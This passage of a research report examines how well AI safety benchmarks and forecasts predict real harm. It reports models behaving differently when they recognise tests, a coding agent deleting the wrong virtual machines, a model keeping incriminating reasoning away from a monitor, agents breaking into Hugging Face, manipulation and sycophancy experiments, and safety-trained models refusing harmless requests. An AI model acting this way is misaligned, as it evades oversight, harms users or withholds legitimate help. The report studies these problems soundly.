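The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first ratio on the right is the error from the replay, since it compares the same model on the same conversations under different conditions. The second is the error from using older conversations. The two errors can offset each other, for example if the replay halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

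The largest errors came mainly from the replay. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software, which they have since changed. Web searches and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results change over time.

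The researchers also tracked weekly failure rates while the same model was in use. The median variation within a model's time in use was greater than the median change from one model to the next, but for the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more. OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly changes reflect these adjustments as well as changes in what people asked.

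Some of the variation must also be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample covers about seven weeks, so a behaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice in an average week. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of comparing failure rates before and after a release, because a fall of a fifth in the month after a new model arrives may be no larger than the usual variation under the old one. Randomly assigning users, as described earlier, avoids this problem.

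### Models that can tell a test from real use

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, which covered scheming and cheating as well as mathematics and programming, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Most of these were recognisable from obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

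A test score can misrepresent how a model behaves in live use if the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. In an invented example, two models both fail on 4% of requests they take to be real and 1% of those they take to be tests. The older model recognises half of the test prompts, so its measured failure rate is 2.5%. The newer one recognises all of them, so its measured rate is 1%, which is 60% lower, although both models fail 4% of the time in live use. A model could also behave worse on tests, for instance if it reasons that nobody can get hurt in a made-up scenario.

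A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it during the task, so an automated monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested on its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. The monitor found such statements in 26.8% of runs on scheming tests, 1.2% of runs on cheating tests and 0.018% of real conversations. The 26.8% figure comes mostly from one large test about sabotaging safety research. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests, the monitor found no such statements.

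Reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work, which the researchers call metagaming, was more common. It appeared in 62% of runs on scheming tests and 76% on cheating tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The monitor also rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 on scheming tests, 72.7 on cheating tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A stronger experiment would remove the signs of a test and measure how much the failure rate changes.

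The difficult prompts probably didn't perform poorly because models recognized they were being tested. Those prompts come from real conversations, and OpenAI considers its tests based on production traffic free of this problem. Test recognition is a more serious concern for tests with invented scenarios, especially tests of whether a model would deceive or sabotage.

### Repeating the forecasts with public conversations

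Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies to 100,000 of them. The average error against real production rates was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used the replies to predict which of two models would have the lower production rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than chance.

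Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the check to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. They also ranked the models within each category by their rates on WildChat and in production, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57. This is a more demanding check than a correlation across categories, which can be high just because the forecasts identify which kinds of misbehaviour are common.

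The forecasts were much worse for behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. For six categories of this kind, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all the dishonesty-related categories, and may result from a few rates close to zero. Worse forecasts for these categories are unsurprising in any case, because about two thirds of the conversations they sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

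Outsiders also cannot see a model's full written reasoning, which the judge uses to decide, for example, whether the model knew a claim was false. Without it, the average error in those categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A brief search found no other developer or outside evaluator that had checked such forecasts against live traffic, though some may have. Sheahan and Carroll applied the WildChat method to 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models in long invented conversations. Eleven models appeared in both, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as fewer invented facts. They had no production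 data from the other developers, so they couldn't check whether either ranking matches behaviour in live use.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts for new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. It estimates that about 56 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, before the product's other safeguards take effect. When the next model came out in July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the simulation had changed too much for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts.

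The new forecast for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000. Most of the difference from 56 is probably due to the changed measurement, because harassment did not differ significantly between the two models in the new simulation. A reader comparing the two cards could easily mistake the drop for a sixfold improvement.

The GPT-5.6 card also reports both test results and forecasts for ordinary use. In one test, a model plays a user with mental health problems and tries to get unsafe replies from the model under test over a long conversation. The share of unsafe replies fell twentyfold, from 18% for GPT-5.5 to 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation forecast that unsafe replies about mental health in ordinary conversations would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. For sexual content, the failure rate on difficult prompts fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%, while the simulation forecast a 40% rise. OpenAI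 did not correct these forecasts for the number of categories it compared, and it published the card before there was live traffic to check them against.

For coding agents, a replay must not touch real systems, since the new model might delete files or leak passwords, so a second model simulates the tool responses. In the June study, this second model had access to the original task, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services. When a judge was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked this access, the judge chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

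OpenAI used this method to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 when the company's own staff used it. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI found increases of similar size. In one recorded case, an agent couldn't find three virtual machines its user had told it to delete, and wiped three others instead. This check comes closer than most to measuring harm, since that user may have lost work.

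The halving of serious flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, mentioned at the start, also came from a simulation of internal coding tasks. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. For GPT-5.6, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading that reasoning. If it did the same for Astra, some of the fall may reflect misbehaviour that was harder to see. Comparing the two models on their actions alone would help to show how much of the fall was a real drop in misbehaviour.

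## Trials that measure what happens to people

A failure rate in production traffic measures only what a model wrote. Whether anyone is harmed depends on what a person does with the reply, which is the term *h* in the harm sum. Researchers can study that step in randomised trials, which compare what people decide, do or suffer after using a model with the outcomes for people who use a different model or none.

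Several trials with hundreds or thousands of participants have appeared since 2025. The danger they found was often higher or lower than benchmarks had suggested.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies fear that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. By 2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners with hands-on laboratory work.

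In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers registered the main endpoint in advance. It was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

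Four people in the model group managed this (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

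Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to succeed, a gap of 15 percentage points. The interval for the actual gap, calculated from the counts, runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the model group. A gain of 15 points is therefore very unlikely, but the models may have doubled a low success rate.

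Other measures suggested a possible benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. More people in the model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times the internet group's. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

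The written test and lab results differ partly because experts write the test questions, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For these beginners, the benchmarks seem to have overstated the danger. More practised users and the stronger models released since could do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

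The trial did not compare a safer model with a riskier one, but it helps set an upper limit on what a safer model could achieve. Suppose that access multiplies the success rate on a task by 1.42, and that people the model refuses do as well as the internet group. A model that refused every such request would then reduce the success rate by 30% (1 − 1/1.42), or by 62% if the true effect is at the top of the interval. A new version that refused only somewhat more often would reduce it by less.

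### Medical decisions with and without a chatbot

Medicine offers a clearer case of a benchmark making a product look safer than it is. Language models score nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. In late 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of an illness, drawn from ten scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

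The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of a little under half. The interval is calculated as if all answers were independent, although most participants gave two. Even if each person's second answer added no information, the interval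 would widen only to about 1.3 to 2.3.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models produced an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final answers were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

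Because participants were randomly assigned to a model, the trial also tests whether a higher-scoring model leads to better decisions. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. The published test statistics imply that users of either model scored within about two points of the control group, and that GPT-4o's users did at most about three points better than Llama 3's. The margin of error on that difference is six to eight points, depending on how similar each person's two answers were. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but GPT-4o's users did not gain the full 16 points over Llama 3's.

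Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams, and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios than people did.

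In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the fall from 95% to 34% a better benchmark could have revealed. Accuracy fell to 83% when they replaced the doctors' descriptions with messages that patients wrote, and to 64% when they also replaced single messages with conversations of several turns. A benchmark could include both changes, which together account for 31 points. The remaining 30 points appear only when people make the final decision, so measuring them requires data on what people do. How the 31 points divide between the two changes depends on the order of the changes, and Raman and colleagues do not expect the same split elsewhere.

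In a trial by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers received advice from a language model. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and preferred the notes written with the model's help, but they became no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

Nobody in Bean and colleagues' trial was ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or consider the answer more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher model scores will lead to better results for users or only widen the gap between the two.

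### Fewer manipulative replies, similar influence

Researchers can produce a benchmark gain deliberately by changing a model's instructions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. For another, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive. A third group read cards that also favoured one option.

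An LLM judge scored the policy conversations and found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second, a 71% drop. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed or strengthened their views, or agreed to sign a petition. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did.

On the other topics, the version with manipulative instructions strengthened more people's existing views about investments and changed more people's minds about supplements. But the researchers detected no difference between the two versions in how many people committed part of their payment, though a larger trial might find one.

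Some tactics may backfire. Participants' views changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned other people. These links are less reliable than the randomised comparison, because the way participants argued may have prompted some of the tactics. If the links reflect cause and effect, a developer could improve a model's manipulation score by removing appeals to guilt, and the model would be as influential as before, or more so.

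Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it bypasses their judgement. On this view, the lower rate of manipulation is itself a reduction in harm, though someone who cares only about bad decisions would need to see fewer of those.

Changing how a model behaves can affect people after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people described a real conflict from their own lives to one of two models. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other did not flatter. The main result, stated in the title, concerns what people intended to do rather than what they later did.

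### A month of conversations

Harm to mental health may take weeks to develop, so a trial has to follow people for at least that long. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with 981 people. Each used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

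Participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also spent less time with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so this result is not evidence that longer use caused the loneliness or dependence.

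The comparisons between groups are stronger evidence, but they adjust for time spent, which the type of chatbot affected. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot and 6.16 with the expressive voice. After the adjustment, voice users scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bias the comparison, and it leaves out any harm that voice causes by keeping people talking.

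*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a change in a benchmark score. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also scored 100 released models for the same behaviour on 100 test prompts, and the average score rose by about one point a year on a scale from 1 to 10.

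The warmer versions made people more attached. On a scale from 0 to 100, their users felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood than users of the colder versions. But there was no detectable difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

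That interval rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks, but not serious harm to a few people. If the warmer versions had left 2% of users worse off by one standard deviation, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval.

Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and fell with the warmest, so a lower score for seeking relationships was not always better, even for attachment. If a developer toned down the warmest version to the moderate one, its score would improve, but users would probably become more attached. The typical model released in 2025 scored between the unmodified Llama and the moderately warm version, so this evidence suggests that a further rise in score would increase attachment, up to a point.

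The length of the trial also mattered. Users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. After a month of conversations, users' wish for AI companionship was 5.8 points higher with the warmer versions. In a parallel study, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that wish a month later. A short trial would have exaggerated how much people like the warmer versions and missed the increase in their wish for AI companionship.

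The topic of conversation seems to have mattered more for emotional health than which version people used. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the topics, and people who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics (0.01 to 0.11).

### Comparing an old model with a new one

Trials that compare access to a model with no access, such as the biology trial, estimate the effect of having the model. A developer who reports a better score is making a claim about the difference between two versions. Finding that both versions are better than no model, or that both are worse, would not show how much they differ.

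*DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, reports gains that such a trial could test. GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. Expressions of romantic interest fell from 50.0% to 21.1%, and help with self-harm fell from 3.0% to zero. These are large improvements in behaviours that could plausibly hurt someone. A brief search found no trial from 2026 that compared what happened to users of a released model with what happened to users of a safer successor, though one may exist.

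In such a trial, researchers would randomly assign consenting participants to use either GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 for several months, without telling them which. Interviewers who also don't know which version each person is using would assess delusions and self-harm at the start and end. The researchers would run the benchmark on each version with the same instructions and filters that participants get, and measure how often each version fails in participants' own conversations. If one version scored better on the benchmark but its users did not experience less harm, the researchers could see whether it failed just as often in conversation, or failed less often without reducing harm. A third group without a chatbot would show whether using either version is better than using none.

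This trial would give one pair of effects, one on the score and one on harm. Kirk and colleagues' five versions give four pairs if each modified version is compared with the unmodified model, but all four pairs come from the same kind of change to the same model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists threats to such a trial that also arose in the biology study. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI tools occasionally. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the last weeks, and the model group got access to them. Such a change is acceptable in a study of access to the latest models, but not in a comparison between two versions. The guidelines also note that AI organisations use "uplift" in different ways. Most use it to mean how much a model improves what people can do, but OpenAI has used it for an improvement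 in the model itself, so an uplift figure does not always come from a study with people.

Ethics also limits how directly a trial can measure harm. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in participants would be indefensible. These studies therefore use invented patients, fictitious supplements and a harmless virus. Their endpoints are still surrogates for harm, though closer to it than benchmark scores.

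An endpoint of this kind is common enough to measure. Detecting a rise in correct choices of care from 43% to 48% would take about 1,550 people per group, which the researchers who ran these trials could recruit. A trial that counted injuries would need far more people. A developer could run such a comparison before each release, using its current model as the control, because participants would face no more risk than they already do as customers unless the new model turned out to be worse.

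## Harm recorded after release, and harm moved elsewhere

The largest of these trials involved about 10,000 people, whereas a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. The developer of a released model can work at that larger scale by comparing production traffic before and after a safety change, but these comparisons usually cover only the model's replies. Public incident databases collect reports of injuries, frauds and other losses, but rarely with enough detail to tell whether a new version of a model made such harm less likely.

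### Before and after a change to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, then a version of GPT-5. OpenAI wanted the model to respond better to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, who may be thinking of suicide or self-harm, or who rely on the chatbot emotionally at the expense of their relationships or obligations. The company also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models.

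| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users who show possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that show possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in the failure rate in production traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Failure rate on difficult test conversations, earlier and updated GPT-5 | 73% to 8% (−89%) | 23% to 9% (−61%) | 50% to 3% (−94%) |
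| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that small differences in method can change the figures a lot.

Software graded the test replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI does not explain who or what graded the live replies, though a footnote mentions a system that flags unsafe conversations and sometimes raises false alarms. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifiers failed to block some content, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

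In these figures, OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines as a failure, so a slightly clumsy reply may count as much as one that encourages suicide. For live traffic, the company gives only relative falls in the failure rate, so a 65% fall could mean going from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

All three live failure rates fell along with the test results, which is some evidence that this test predicts behaviour in use. But the clinicians saw the largest improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the software measured the smallest. The two comparisons start from different models, so both could be right.

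OpenAI mentions no randomized comparison group, so other changes over the same weeks could explain part of the 65% drop, though a drop that large is probably not ordinary week-to-week variation. More importantly, OpenAI gives no figures on what happened to the users, such as how many called a hotline or harmed themselves.

### Fewer failures per conversation, more conversations

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use OpenAI's figures to estimate how many times a year chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where an American user sought support. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot failed in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the failure rate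 fell by 44%, from 60% to 33%, while the number of failures rose by two thirds.

They call this pattern "mitigating" because each conversation has become safer, even though more people are exposed. Using rough guesses about the uncertainty in each number, they give this classification a 58.6% probability. They give 9.8% to conversations having become both more dangerous and more common, and the rest to the data being too uncertain to tell.

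The totals are probably much too high because Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's difficult test conversations, not from average traffic. If the test exaggerates the failure rate by the same factor in both years, the trend is still correct. They also assume that other companies' chatbots fail as often as OpenAI's, although Google, for example, had published no comparable data on Gemini by May 2026.

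Yearly totals also don't show how failures changed within 2025. In this estimate, ChatGPT's failure rate was 60% until July, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, a fall of 87%. Its weekly users grew from 300 million in January to about 850 million in December. Multiplying the two gives 62% fewer failures a week at the end of the year than at the start. But the clinicians found only 52% fewer undesired replies than with GPT-4o, the model that the estimate assumes for January. With that figure, weekly failures would have risen by 36%, so the direction of the change depends on whose grading is used.

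### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about AI mishaps. Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* lists 148 new records for May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to Incident 1618. Atherton's earlier roundups list 101 for August to October 2025, 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and 109 for February to April 2026.

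Atherton, who edits the roundups, warns against reading these numbers as a measure of how often harm occurs. About 15 of the 148 new records concern fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, because he searched the local press there and worked backwards. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake alert that failed in 2023. Only 11 records are in the group covering self-harm, violence and dangerous advice involving chatbots, compared with 18 about robots and vehicles and 27 about scams and impersonation.

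The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which held about 18,000 entries at the end of September 2026. It includes both incidents, in which harm occurred, and "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. Of 16 entries dated 29 September, nine are hazards. One is a bank's warning that a shopping agent from Meta might cut into Apple's revenue, and another is a forecast of how many Americans will have to change occupations by 2035.

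The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models choose and label the monitor's entries. The models group news articles about an event for four days, after which a new article is likely to create a separate entry. A lawsuit that stays in the news for months could produce several entries about one injury.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much incident totals depend on the counting method. When they searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database gave two matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but two of the 2025 entries each describe large numbers of conversations. Counting conversations instead of entries raised the 2025 total from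 12 to between 10,014 and 110,025, while the 2024 total stayed at two.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It describes this as an acceleration of documented harm and a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. But the number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

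$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

The count of recorded harms grew by a factor of 2.43 between 2023 and 2025, but the count alone doesn't show whether harm per use rose or fell. Suppose use tripled. If journalists and volunteers recorded the same share of harms in both years, harm per use fell by 19% (2.43 / 3 = 0.81). If the share they recorded doubled, harm per use fell by 60%. If the share halved, harm per use rose by 62%.

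The share of harms that people record may have moved in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger, which would mean that the counts understate the growth in harm. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share also depends on how much other AI news there is. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media reports give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

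The AI Incident Database also continues to add incidents from past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). When the latest year is compared with an earlier one, editors have had less time to fill in the latest count.

Comparing reported incidents with general complaints about AI can help separate changes in reporting from changes in AI behaviour. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched users' public posts for cases where AI systems seemed to scheme against them, and found 65 in the month to 12 November 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026. As a baseline, it also tracked posts that mention AI together with any negative reaction. This baseline can show whether people were complaining more, but not whether they were using AI agents more.

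A count of incidents gives every record the same weight. The latest batch in the AI Incident Database includes one incident in which a system skipped graduates' names at a college ceremony, and another in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part in a deadly air strike on a primary school. If the first kind became rarer and the second more common, the count could fall while total harm rose.

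### Harm outside the measured categories

Incident records are more useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody was testing for. An entry in the OECD monitor describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had asked for the attack, so a test of how often a model refuses users' hacking requests would not have covered it. Adding up the harm in users' conversations would also miss it, because it happened during testing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies only 2% of the AI Incident Database's records as pre-deployment. Accidents in testing may be rare, or companies may seldom disclose them.

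Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 incidents involving children and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How organisations deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour or a technical fault | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In 2023, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures never used the app, so protections for users could not have helped them. At an American school, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This was an ordinary error, but nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded.

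Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. The incidents make this plausible, but the study didn't check how the models involved had scored on any benchmark. Its categories also understate what better models could prevent. For example, it counts Snapchat's chatbot discussing unsuitable topics with 13-year-olds as a deployment case, although a test could measure how often a model does that. Another 146 deployment cases involve chatbots or other products that encouraged people to trust or depend on them too much. The researchers treat the causes as provisional because two people coding the same incident often assigned it different causes.

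### What better records would contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases lack the details needed to explain an incident, such as logs of the agent's actions, information about the system and descriptions of its tools. To test a benchmark against incidents, researchers would also need to know which version of the model was running and with which safeguards. They could then divide each version's incidents by its number of conversations and compare the resulting rates with the benchmark scores.

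*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects incident counts with methods from epidemiology. It divides the counts by a measure of exposure, adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search data to account for changes in public attention. Records of prevented harm would also help, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that people seldom report when a safeguard worked. It also states that its counts do not estimate how common failures are or how well controls work.

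New laws will fill only part of the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's law and, from 2027, New York's cover only the largest developers and the most serious events, and neither provides for public disclosure.

Even with complete records, a lower failure rate in one category could come with more harm elsewhere. That harm could come from refusals, from people moving to other systems, or from changes in the model's other behaviour.

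### Refusing legitimate requests

In the 2026 paper *Safety for Whom?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse harmful political requests. The paper reports that unsafe replies to a broader set of harmful prompts fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, but the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

Whether this offsets the benefit depends on how often the model receives each kind of request. Suppose that a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest. The training would prevent about 261 unsafe replies and cause 7,200 needless refusals, or about 28 refusals for each unsafe reply prevented. It would still reduce total harm if an unsafe reply does more than 28 times as much damage as a needless refusal, which is easier to believe of instructions for a weapon than of an offensive joke.

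Developers tune their products more carefully than this. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts. They refused 15% to 45% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that sound more dangerous. A developer who reported only XSTest could claim to have nearly stopped its model from refusing harmless prompts. The paper tested the models at one point in time, so its figures don't show whether tighter safety training raised or lowered the refusal rate.

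*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models as controllers for a robot that assists patients and found no general trade-off between refusing harmful instructions and carrying out harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and the rank correlation between this rate and the rate of carrying out harmful instructions was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Within a single developer's family of models, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. The comparison within families is more relevant to a new release, since both versions come from the same developer, and it suggests that needless refusals partly offset the reduction in harm. The size of this offset in live use is harder to judge, because a limited search found no developer that publishes its rate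 of needless refusals in production traffic.

### Misuse that moves to another system

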